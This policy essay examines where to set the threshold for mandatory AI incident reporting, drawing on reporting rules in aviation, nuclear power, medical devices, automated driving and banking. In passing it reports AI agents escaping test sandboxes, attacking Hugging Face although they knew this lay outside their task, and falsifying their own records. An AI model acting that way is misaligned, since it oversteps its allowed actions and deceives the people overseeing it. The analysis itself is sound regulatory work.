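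A few reports can also suggest a trend that doesn't exist. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, nine days apart, "do not establish an industry pattern", although they did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. If the number of reports triples after a lower threshold takes effect, legislators could easily conclude that models have become more dangerous, when companies may just have started looking for incidents.

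Legislators have been fairly restrained so far. On 4 September, Scott Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called the breach a "warning shot", but they asked for a safety pact among the companies, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's legislative session was in its final days two weeks earlier, so they may have been short of time.

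Legislators would still hear vivid stories about AI incidents if the reporting threshold were high. The incidents of 2026 came out anyway, through victims, journalists and volunteers, often months late and with important facts missing. Regular reports would at least let officials check whether an incident in the headlines was typical before they wrote a rule about it.

Starting with narrow criteria and widening them later, as Bommasani and colleagues advise, is a sensible precaution against hasty rules, and SB 53 requires the state to review the law every year. But this approach depends on the narrow criteria producing some reports to review. If Cal OES receives none, it cannot tell from its files whether the threshold is too high, and the Legislature will have to decide whether to lower it with no more evidence than it had when it passed the law.

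## How other industries report events that hurt nobody

Legislators who want AI developers to report low-harm incidents can borrow from industries that already require such reports. However, in the nine American industries that Wei and Heim studied, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, and near misses tend to go to voluntary systems. Some regulators do require reports when nobody is hurt, and they define reportable events in several ways.

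| Regime | What is reportable even if nobody is hurt | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | A malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred | 30 days |
| Workplaces, Great Britain | Events on a fixed list of dangerous occurrences | Notice as quickly as practicable, report within 10 days |
| Aviation, US | Listed serious incidents | Immediately |
| Aviation, EU | Listed occurrences that may be a significant risk to safety | 72 hours |
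| Nuclear reactors, US | Listed events, including the loss of a safety function | 1, 4 or 8 hours under the long-standing rules |
| Automated driving, US | Crashes that deploy an airbag or damage property | 5 days, or the middle of the next month |

### Medical devices: if the malfunction happened again

In the United States, the federal regulation in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires medical device manufacturers to report a malfunction if the same fault would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. Suppose a nurse notices that a pump is about to deliver ten times the right dose of morphine and switches it off before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer still has to report it, because a nurse might not notice the next time. It probably doesn't have to report a pump with a scratched case.

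The word "likely" is hard to apply, and guidance from the FDA, which receives the reports, has a separate entry on how to judge it. *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, from UTMB, a Texas medical university, treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence "is not remote". A one-in-fifty chance might meet that standard, though few people would call that likely.

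The 30 days start when the manufacturer receives information, from any source, that reasonably suggests a reportable event has occurred, so the manufacturer cannot wait until it is certain. It must also investigate each event, evaluate the cause, explain any gaps in its report and send a supplement if it learns more. AI developers in California may amend a report but do not have to.

The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, covering deaths and injuries as well as malfunctions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in the agency's central database. That suggests a purely voluntary system would collect far fewer. The total is not a measure of whether devices have become safer, because it also grows when hospitals use more devices.

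### British workplaces: a fixed list

Employers in Great Britain check what happened against a list in *The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* (2013), known as RIDDOR, and mostly don't have to predict anything. The first entry is the collapse, overturning or failure of a load-bearing part of lifting equipment, so a firm has to report a crane that topples onto an empty site. According to North East Lincolnshire Council's *Accidents and incidents*, the firm must notify the authorities by the quickest practicable means and send a report within 10 days.

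*Dangerous occurrences*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), goes through the list's 87 paragraphs. Many entries have a physical limit. A scaffold collapse counts if the scaffold was more than 5 metres high, contact with a bare overhead power line counts if the voltage is above 200 volts, and a fire counts if it stops work for more than 24 hours. An employer can check most of these limits with a simple measurement. Other entries need some judgement. For example, the failure of a pressure vessel is reportable only if it could have killed someone. HSE tells employers that they need no complex analysis, just a reasonable view of whether there was a real risk of harm.

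Parts of the list are out of date. HSE's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026) describes a tunnelling project in which water suddenly flooded a small underground chamber where people were working in compressed air. They escaped through an emergency decompression, which is itself dangerous. The event was not reportable, because the list covers mines but not tunnels. The list also omits offshore wind farms and geothermal wells, although geothermal wells present a similar hazard to the oil and gas wells it covers. HSE is now proposing to fill these gaps, 13 years after the regulations took effect.

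HSE also wants to change some of the wording that calls for judgement. Several kinds of diving incident are reportable only if they cause "a significant risk of personal injury" to a diver. HSE proposes to delete this condition because it considers it highly subjective and says that companies often use it to avoid reporting. Yet it wants to add a similar condition for objects that fall from a building under construction. These would become reportable only if they could cause death or a specified serious injury, because HSE fears it would otherwise receive too many reports.

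The difference makes sense because HSE expects fewer than ten extra reports a year from the diving change, but about 450 from falling objects even with the condition. A regulator needs a test of seriousness for events whose harmless versions happen every day, but not for rare events.

HSE received roughly 94,000 reports of all kinds in 2024/25, judging by its statement that 7,742 reports, or 8.2% of the total, did not qualify. Most reports concern injuries. About a third of the reports HSE handles go forward for possible follow-up. HSE's *Annex 1*, the cost analysis for the consultation, estimates that the wider list would add 725 to 1,054 reports of dangerous occurrences a year. The annual statistics described in HSE's *RIDDOR Background Quality Report* (2025) count deaths and injuries but not dangerous occurrences, so they cannot show whether the list has prevented accidents.

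### Aviation: a duty for the worst events and a confidential channel for the rest

US aviation rules also list serious incidents that aircraft operators must report even if everyone lands safely, including a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls and a crew member too ill to work. The operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, but has to follow up with a written report only if the board asks. The NTSB cannot regulate or fine airlines, and it lets outside experts take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim think this has made companies more willing to cooperate.

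The European Union requires reports of less serious events. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report listed occurrences that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety. An employee has 72 hours to tell the organisation, which then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. If the organisation identifies an actual or potential risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and normally finish the analysis within three months. The authority therefore receives an explanation as well as an alert. The American state laws on AI do not guarantee such an explanation.

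The best-known system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), is voluntary. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report mistakes and hazards. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees a report, and the FAA cannot use the report for enforcement, with some exceptions. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty for it. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

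ASRS had received more than two million reports by 2023, or about 40,000 a year since 1975. Wei and Heim say it succeeded partly because NASA runs it rather than the FAA, the regulator, and partly because the FAA involved the industry early in the design. Its reports have revealed hazards that no other source had, and ASRS regularly sends warnings to pilots and maintenance crews.

Aviation's confidential reporting system has proved difficult to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system for close calls, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. NASA's involvement and similar promises to people who report were not enough without the industry's support.

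### Nuclear power: when a safeguard is missing

Nuclear regulators can treat an event as serious even if no radiation escapes. American rules have long required reactor operators to report a declared emergency within an hour and various other events within four or eight hours. Operators have eight hours to report a condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job, such as shutting down the reactor or removing leftover heat. Suppose engineers discover during a routine test that neither of a plant's backup generators would have started if the power had failed. No accident has happened, but the plant has been running without that protection, so the operator must report it. The operator must also submit a written report on the cause and the planned repairs within 60 days.

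The operator already has a list of the safety functions its licence depends on. To apply this trigger, it only has to establish whether one of them was unavailable, not estimate the chance of a disaster.

Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to explain the severity of an event to the public in a consistent way. The scale runs from 0 to 7, and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the two events at level 7. An event can reach level 3 because safeguards failed, even if nobody received a dose of radiation. The scale ranks events after they happen and does not determine which ones an operator must report to its own regulator.

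Countries also share reports with each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. According to Wei and Heim, the agency generally expects a country to have a national reporting system before joining an international one. National authorities can then pass on only the reports with lessons for other countries. This filtering matters more as the reporting threshold falls, because more of the reports will describe minor faults that are of little use abroad.

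### Automated driving: a threshold that the regulator has already moved

Automated driving is the closest precedent for frontier AI, because its rules concern software that acts by itself and cover prototypes. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued its first standing order on crash reports in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to companies the agency names individually, 106 at the latest count.

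The order separates automated driving systems, which can do all the driving at least in some conditions, from driver assistance that a human must supervise. For both, a company has five days to report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash did any of the following:

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital;
- involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
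- set off an airbag.

Automated driving systems have a lower threshold. Their makers and operators must also report within five days if any vehicle needs towing. They must report a minor crash by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report it only if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. For example, a company must report a scratch if its robotaxi reversed into a parked car, but not if a human driver rolled into the robotaxi while it was stationary.

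A company cannot delay a report by disputing the facts, because NHTSA's deadline runs from when the company receives notice of a crash, and even an unverified allegation in a newspaper counts as notice. California's AI law, by contrast, starts the clock when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which leaves more room for internal debate. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. It also intends to publish nearly everything in the reports, and companies may request confidentiality for only three fields.

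NHTSA relaxed several requirements in June 2025. Its reasons appear in NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a filing from 2026.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a death, a hospital visit or a vulnerable road user | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days, with updates only for important changes |
| Crashes under driver assistance in which a vehicle needs towing | Report | No report, unless another trigger applies |
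| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | Report all | Report only above the new limits |
| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports | One report is usually enough |
| A month with nothing to report | Confirm this to NHTSA | No filing |

The one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies usually contacted the agency directly about the most notable crashes anyway. Some commenters had warned that a rushed report was more likely to be wrong. Duplicate reports added little information and sometimes confused investigators.

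The changes also had a political reason. According to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, presented them as a way for companies to develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process. NHTSA now estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319, although some of the fall comes from better estimates and more practised staff.

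Most of these changes removed paperwork with little loss of information, but ending the monthly confirmations may be a mistake. A company with nothing to report used to have to say so each month, so if it filed nothing, it had missed a deadline. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them, which is the same ambiguity found in voluntary systems.

Even after the changes, NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, including 2,615 on minor crashes of automated driving systems. It describes the order as a primary source of information about possible defects. Its older early-warning system did not identify which vehicles had automated driving, and covered a crash only if someone had claimed that a defect caused it. But NHTSA notes on its data page that companies reporting under the order sometimes recorded driver assistance as automated driving, or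 the reverse.

The order covers many low-harm incidents but no near misses, because a "crash" requires physical impact. If a robotaxi runs a red light and misses a cyclist by a few centimetres, the order does not require a report. NHTSA can still open an investigation if it hears of a near miss.

### Whether reporting makes an industry safer

It is hard to show that reporting these events prevents accidents. Regulators usually introduce a reporting duty for a whole industry at once, which leaves no comparable group without it. Flying has become much safer since ASRS began, but airlines also bought better aircraft, trained crews in better simulators and installed warning systems. Counting reports doesn't help either, because a rise may mean that there is more danger or that people have become more willing to report.

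Wei and Heim cite research by Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke (1999) for the view that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events. That is plausible, but it does not isolate the effect of reporting. Careful managers may be the reason a company has fewer near misses, fewer accidents and better reports. Advocates of reporting also usually have in mind a rise in near-miss reports, which is different from a fall in near misses.

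The clearest causal estimate in Wei and Heim's survey comes from cybersecurity, where American states have had different laws. Kesari (2023) found that a duty to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

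These results support mandatory reporting in general more than they support reporting near misses. A data breach is a harmful event, and mandatory reporting probably works by deterrence, because companies improve their security to avoid having to report a breach. Deterrence might also work for AI sandbox failures, but it depends on reports having consequences, whereas ASRS works by removing most of the consequences of reporting.

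In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. The accident was one of the reasons for creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

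The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also had a precedent. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve had stuck open and operators had misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they caught the error in time. The regulator and the reactor's manufacturer both knew about the incident, but nobody made sure that operators at similar plants understood the danger. At Three Mile Island, the same sequence led to a partial meltdown.

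The two cases suggest different remedies, because the warning before the TWA crash had not left one company, while the warning before Three Mile Island had reached the regulator and had no effect. Both cases were also chosen with hindsight, since investigators look for a precedent after a disaster and seldom count the near misses that no disaster followed. They show that a report can contain the information needed to prevent an accident, but not how often mandatory reporting will prevent one. Wei and Heim did not carry out a full cost-benefit analysis, and they accept that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

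### The accident pyramid

Many arguments for near-miss reporting rest on a pyramid that H. W. Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, proposed in 1931. He claimed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If the proportions are fixed, a company can prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents, and a regulator can estimate the risk of a disaster by counting small events.

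Later critics, notably the safety engineer Fred Manuele, pointed out that Heinrich's original records were no longer available, so nobody could check his figures. Other data don't match his figures. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. That is at least 82 harmless incidents for each major one, and could be far more if the share causing major harm was well below 1%.

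In British figures, the ratio of injuries to deaths depends heavily on how injuries are counted. HSE recorded 124 deaths of workers in accidents in 2024/25 and received reports of 59,219 non-fatal injuries to employees, or about 480 for each death. But HSE also estimates, over a three-year period, that accidents injure about 623,000 workers a year, which makes the ratio about 5,000 to one. Because the ratio can change tenfold with the source of the data, it is a poor basis for predicting disasters.

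The more serious criticism is that minor and major accidents can have different causes. A company's safety statistics may include both a worker's slip on a wet floor and a refinery explosion, but keeping floors dry does not prevent explosions. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Investigators found that managers had taken low rates of personal injury as a sign that the plant was safe, while the equipment and procedures that prevented explosions were deteriorating.

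Small events can still serve as warnings, but a regulator has to choose ones that share a cause with the large events. The device rule and the nuclear rules do this because they base reporting on a recurrence or a missing safeguard. Counting all unwanted actions by AI models would repeat the mistake made at Texas City.

### The events that nobody reports

In its quality report, HSE estimates that employers report only about half of the non-fatal injuries to employees that they are legally required to report. It can make this estimate because workers report the same kinds of injury in a national household survey. For deaths, HSE investigates every case, draws on several other sources and believes it misses almost none.

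Those figures don't cover dangerous occurrences, which could well be reported at a lower rate. An injured worker can tell a survey about the injury, but if a crane falls on an empty site, only the firm's staff may know about it once the crane has been cleared away. If reporting is nearly complete for deaths and about half complete for injuries, a low threshold for AI incidents will probably produce a less complete record than a high one, and a regulator should not treat the number of reports as the number of events.

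Fear of legal consequences is one reason incidents go unreported. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies also exploit vague rules. When NHTSA's requirements on defect documents were unclear, car manufacturers gave misleading answers and denied that problems were related to safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the problems the agency had identified.

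Reports from more sources can fill some of the gap. The FAA receives reports of an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. The air traffic organisation's staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. In a study of an emergency department, patients, families and hospital risk managers identified incidents that the medical staff had not reported. For AI, the equivalent sources would be cloud providers, testing contractors and victims, although victims often do not know whose model was responsible.

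### What carries over to AI

The legal techniques carry over to AI better than the statistics. Like the driving order, an AI rule could cover prototypes and set the reporting deadline from when a company receives a credible allegation. The device rule applies only to products on the market, so a direct copy would miss most of the incidents of 2026, which happened in testing or internal use. The driving order avoids this problem because it applies based on where the event happened, covering a prototype that crashes on a public road but not one that crashes on a closed track. An AI rule could reasonably treat the open internet as the equivalent of the public road.

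Having only a few frontier developers makes a reporting duty easier to run but anonymity harder to protect. A regulator could know every company's safety staff by name, and NHTSA runs its reporting duty with about a hundred companies. However, an anonymous account of agents escaping from a hacking test could have come from only a few companies, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands. Trade unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost none.

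Rates are also hard to calculate because there are few developers and few reports. HSE divides injuries by the number of people at work, which lets it compare industries of different sizes. An AI regulator would need a similar denominator, such as the number of test runs. Anthropic's first review found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, and a report of the break-ins alone would not have shown how rare they were.

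A larger difference is that AI models change faster than devices. The device rule depends on a product staying in use long enough for a fault to recur. A developer could argue that a fault can't recur because it has retired the model, as OpenAI might have argued about a prototype it never planned to release. The phrase "similar device" could answer that argument, because a company's next model usually shares much of the last one's training. But somebody would have to decide how similar the two models are.

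Rules for fast-changing technology also work better if a regulator can revise them. NHTSA has amended its order three times since 2021, and each version lasts for a limited period. It chose to require monthly rather than quarterly reports on minor crashes, partly because companies can change a car's software remotely. Britain's list is part of a formal regulation and has left out tunnels and wind farms for 13 years. A list of AI failures written into a statute in 2025 might not have mentioned agents that share stolen passwords on a message board.

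There is no agreed list of reportable AI incidents yet. Aviation and nuclear regulators drew up their lists from decades of accidents and from engineering knowledge of which parts matter most. Wei and Heim conclude that it is unclear whether AI rules should list types of incident, set thresholds for outcomes or behaviour, or invite reports of anything that might matter. The nuclear approach may suit AI best, because developers know which safeguards they rely on, even if they cannot predict what a model will do when one is missing.

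The older regimes offer the least guidance on deliberate acts. HSE's guide defines the failure of lifting equipment as a mechanical breakdown in normal operation and excludes deliberate damage. ASRS protects people who report inadvertent mistakes. In both, the machine has no aims, so only a person can act deliberately. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, but the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead. A rule for AI incidents would have to specify that a developer's protection depends on its own conduct, not the model's.

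A near miss can also be much stronger evidence of a wider problem when it comes from deliberate action rather than a mechanical fault. If one copy of a model tries to break out of a sandbox, thousands of other copies may have the same tendency, whereas most cranes are probably sound even if one crane's cable snaps. Repairs are less reliable too, because a model can look for another way out. OpenAI tightened its controls in early July and restarted its tests, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

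Investigators of an air crash can usually trust the flight recorder, because the aircraft does not alter it. But AI agents can falsify their own records, as some of those that attacked Hugging Face did, so a developer could report honestly and still be wrong about what its model had done.

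## What a low threshold costs

California's Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident, and there are practical reasons for that limit. A small office that receives thousands of trivial reports could overlook the one that matters. Companies would also have to pay for the extra reports, and some might search their own records less for fear of what they would find.

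### Banks that cry wolf

American banking is a well-documented case of over-reporting. Banks must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. They must also file a suspicious activity report on any transaction they suspect of involving money laundering or certain other crimes. A computer can apply the cash rule, but deciding whether a transaction is suspicious takes judgement.

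Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a mathematical model of how fines affect that judgement. In the model, a bank examines a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank can file a report, which shows investigators that it suspected the transaction, but not how strongly. The government fines the bank if investigators later prosecute a transaction it did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

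The bank will therefore report even a transaction that looks innocent if

*chance of laundering × chance that investigators uncover it × fine > cost of filing.*

Suppose filing a report on a transaction costs a bank $500, the chance that the transaction is laundering is one in 1,000, and investigators would uncover the laundering one time in ten. If the fine for not reporting is $1 million, staying silent costs the bank $100 on average, so it doesn't report. If the fine is above $5 million, reporting is cheaper. In 2004 and 2005, American regulators fined three banks between $24 million and $50 million each for failing to file reports.

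If fines are very low, the bank in the model doesn't monitor its customers. In a middle range, it monitors them and reports only what looks suspicious. Above that range, it reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing. Takáts considers this the worst of the three outcomes, because the bank has paid for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody.

His remedies are lower fines, a fee for each report and a fine-free period for banks with good reporting records. He also concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because governments investigate harmful crimes harder, which already makes it riskier for a bank to stay silent.

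American data from the period fit the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more reports every year, but money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered.

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Pressure from a regulator can therefore increase the number of useful reports as well as useless ones.

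### What happened to the bank reports

FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, received 4.8 million of them from financial institutions in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It also received 21.5 million currency reports.

Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of the currency reports filed in FinCEN's portal from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress. Investigators may not use suspicious activity reports much more often. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study of 19 of its large member banks, found that a median of 4% of the reports filed in 2017 led to a follow-up inquiry.

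The $10,000 limit is low partly because the Treasury set it in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have removed at least 90% of the currency reports.

In 2020 GAO cited an estimate that doubling the dollar limits would have cut currency reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%. Banks blame the number of suspicious activity reports on vague rules and the fear of penalties. In *Testimony of John Court* (2026), a statement to a House subcommittee, the Bank Policy Institute's general counsel objects to a rule that makes banks report any transaction for which they can't identify a lawful purpose. He adds that the examiners who check banks' compliance may not know how investigators use the reports, so they can't tell which ones were worth filing.

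Critics and defenders disagree about how useful the reports are. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that the tax authority's criminal investigators started only 275 cases because of a bank report, in a year when institutions filed 28.7 million reports of all kinds. FinCEN presents the same cases as 11.7% of all the investigations those agents opened, and adds that the main suspect appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of the investigations. This suggests that the reports are more useful as records to search during an investigation than as reasons to open one, though it does not prove that they helped. Reports of AI incidents could be useful in the same way, because after a serious incident investigators could search them for earlier signs, including in reports that had seemed unimportant when they arrived.

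### Data breaches in Europe

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, sets a low threshold for reporting data breaches. An organisation must notify its regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Regulators received an average of 443 notices a day (about 160,000 a year) in the latest annual count, up 22% on the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026).

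The EU may raise the threshold. Slaughter and May's *What changes does the Digital Omnibus make to the EU GDPR* describes a proposal that would require organisations to notify regulators only of breaches that pose a high risk to people, and would extend the deadline to 96 hours. The proposal is meant to reduce the burden on regulators as well as companies. It is not yet law, but national governments agreed their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

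This is probably the best real-world argument against a low threshold for AI, because the EU is reconsidering one after eight years of using it. But a regulator that has received thousands of notices about misdirected emails learns little from another, and it could learn more from a report of an AI escaping its sandbox, because officials have seen very few such escapes. Arnold and Llerena expect that developers could stop reporting some kinds of AI incident once officials understand them well. On that view, a threshold can start low and rise as incidents become familiar.

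### Whether AI developers would over-report

An AI office would have far fewer reports to read than FinCEN, because only a handful of companies are frontier developers, while about 335,000 institutions and other filers report to FinCEN. The number of reports would depend heavily on how companies count incidents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have described this in one report or in 700. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine reports, which would prevent the worst duplication.

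Fear of fines is also a weaker motive for AI developers than for banks. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, whereas California can fine an AI developer at most $1 million per violation. In Takáts's model, very low penalties lead to too little monitoring rather than too many reports, and the states are more likely to have that problem at present. Over-reporting would become a serious risk if a legislature lowered the threshold, kept the wording vague and raised penalties to the level banks face.

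### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can help in judging how many useless reports are worth accepting. Suppose that developers' monitoring tools flag 10,000 odd events a year, of which 20 are informative, meaning that an official would learn something important from reading about them. A strict rule requires reports of 90% of the informative events and 1% of the rest, while a loose rule requires reports of 99% and 10%.

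| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informative reports | 18 | About 20 |
| Uninformative reports | About 100 | About 998 |
| All reports | About 118 | About 1,018 |
| Share that are informative | 15% | 2% |
| Informative reports found if staff can read only 200, chosen at random | 18 | About 4 |

The loose rule produces 900 extra reports, of which an average of 1.8 are informative, so officials must read 500 extra reports for each extra informative one. If they can read only 200 reports a year, the loose rule leaves them worse informed than the strict one, which is a simple form of the dilution Takáts describes.

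Whether the extra reports are worth having depends on what they cost and what a useful one is worth. Let *p* be the chance that an event is informative, *V* the value of an informative report, and *c* the cost of writing and reading one. An uninformative report is worth nothing, so the average value of a report is *p* × *V*. A report is therefore worth making when

*p × V > c*, or equivalently *p > c / V*.

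If *c* is $5,000, the 900 extra reports cost $4.5 million, or $2.5 million for each additional informative one. If an informative report has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster, it is worth $1 million and the strict rule is better. If the chance is one in 100, the report is worth $10 million and the loose rule is better, provided the government hires enough people to read all the reports.

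Even then, developers shouldn't report everything. The loose rule leaves out about 8,980 events, of which only 0.2 are informative on average. A report on one of the excluded events would be worth about $220 but still cost $5,000.

The example favors the strict rule by assuming it catches 18 of the 20 informative events. A rule based on actual harm may catch far fewer, since the state laws probably covered none of the known incidents of 2026. If the strict rule caught only two of the 20, switching to the loose rule would yield one more informative report for about every 50 extra reports, at a cost of roughly $257,000 per additional informative report. The loose rule would then be better even if an informative report were worth only $1 million. The case for a high threshold therefore depends on how well it selects informative events as well as on the number of reports.

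### What companies would pay

The House Financial Services Committee (2026), in a letter to FinCEN, put the cost of complying with the anti-money laundering rules at an estimated $59 billion a year. The estimate covers much more than filing reports, but each report also takes a lot of work. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, cited in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*, banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report. This was about ten times FinCEN's estimate, which left out some of the work banks do before they start writing, such as reviewing alerts.

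At the banks' rate, an AI developer that filed 100 reports a year would need about 2,100 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. That is a small cost for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though the burden would be greater for a smaller frontier developer. A report on a complicated incident could take much longer, but the developer should investigate that incident whether or not it has to report it.

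Deciding what not to report is likely to be the larger burden. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute study reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Anthropic's first review covered about 47,000 transcripts for each break-in it found. Developers can use AI models for much of this reading, as METR did in its investigation, but they would then be relying on those models to report misconduct by similar models.

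Sceptics of state regulation also worry that companies will have to follow several sets of rules. In 2024, Ro Khanna and seven other California members of Congress sent Newsom a letter urging him to reject SB 1047 and calling the risks behind it "hypothetical". After the Hugging Face breach, Khanna told Mission Local that he didn't regret opposing the bill, because the federal government was better placed to regulate AI. He objected to state regulation as a whole rather than to incident reports, but if one state alone lowered its threshold, the three state laws would no longer match. Governments can reduce the duplication by accepting one report for several laws. The EU's proposal for data breaches includes a single entry point for such reports.

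Reporting can also take people away from responding to an emergency. The engineers who understand an incident best are usually the ones trying to stop it, and a lawyer who needs answers for a form will interrupt them. To limit this, Arnold and Llerena would require a fast report only for the most severe incidents, and if even that would interfere with the response, they would accept a brief notice first and the details later. Many low-harm incidents are discovered only after the emergency is over, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models were, so reporting them would not delay the response.

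### The incentive not to look

Requiring a company to report what it finds can discourage it from looking. Arnold and Llerena make this argument about risk assessments, and it applies equally to tests and to searches of old records.

Suppose it would cost a developer $200,000 to search a year of test records. The developer expects the search to save it $300,000 by revealing faults it can fix. The search has a 20% chance of uncovering a reportable incident, and reporting one would cost the developer $1 million in legal fees, lost customers and time spent answering officials' questions.

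With no duty to report, and no plan to publish what it finds, the company gains $100,000 by searching. With the duty, it must subtract 20% of $1 million, so it expects to lose $100,000. If it doesn't search, it has nothing to report, but an incident might still come out some other way. If that happens one time in ten and also costs $1 million, not searching costs the company $20,000 on average, so it is $80,000 better off not searching.

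The American state laws give developers an incentive not to search for incidents, because the reporting deadlines depend on what the developer has discovered or has reason to believe. This has probably done little harm so far, because the laws' high threshold makes a search unlikely to find anything reportable. A lower threshold would make reportable findings more likely, which would strengthen the incentive not to search.

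A low threshold puts only some kinds of testing at risk. Developers have commercial reasons to run tests like ExploitGym, which show how capable their models are. They have less to gain from rereading old transcripts for signs of misconduct, which is how Anthropic found most of its incidents. If a legislature lowers the threshold without requiring monitoring, developers could stop doing some of the searches that produced the evidence for lowering it.

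The direct solution is to require a minimum amount of testing and monitoring. A company then can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, but it can still look carelessly, so someone has to check the quality of its testing and monitoring. Another solution is to change what the company pays. In the example, it would search if reporting an incident it had found itself cost less than $600,000, or if an incident it had failed to look for cost more than $5 million when outsiders discovered it.

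### When lower penalties help

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the standard theory of self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the fine for a violation is $1 million and the authorities detect one violation in ten. A company that stays silent expects to pay $100,000. It will confess if the fine for confessing is slightly less than that.

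The lower fine does not make violations more attractive, because a company deciding whether to take care still expects to pay about $100,000 if something goes wrong. The authorities save money because they don't have to investigate companies that confess. Kaplow and Shavell argue for reducing the fine rather than waiving it. If companies that confessed paid nothing, they would have less reason to prevent violations.

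The discount must be larger when detection is less likely. A company almost certain to escape detection will confess only if it pays almost nothing. The theory assumes that the company knows about the violation. If it has to search first, the discount must also be large enough to make the search worthwhile.

This is hard to apply to the state AI laws, because they penalise a developer for failing to report an incident rather than for the incident itself, so the state has no fine for the incident to discount. Most of the harm to a developer from reporting comes from customers, courts and bad publicity, which the state can only partly control, for instance through a safe harbour or confidentiality.

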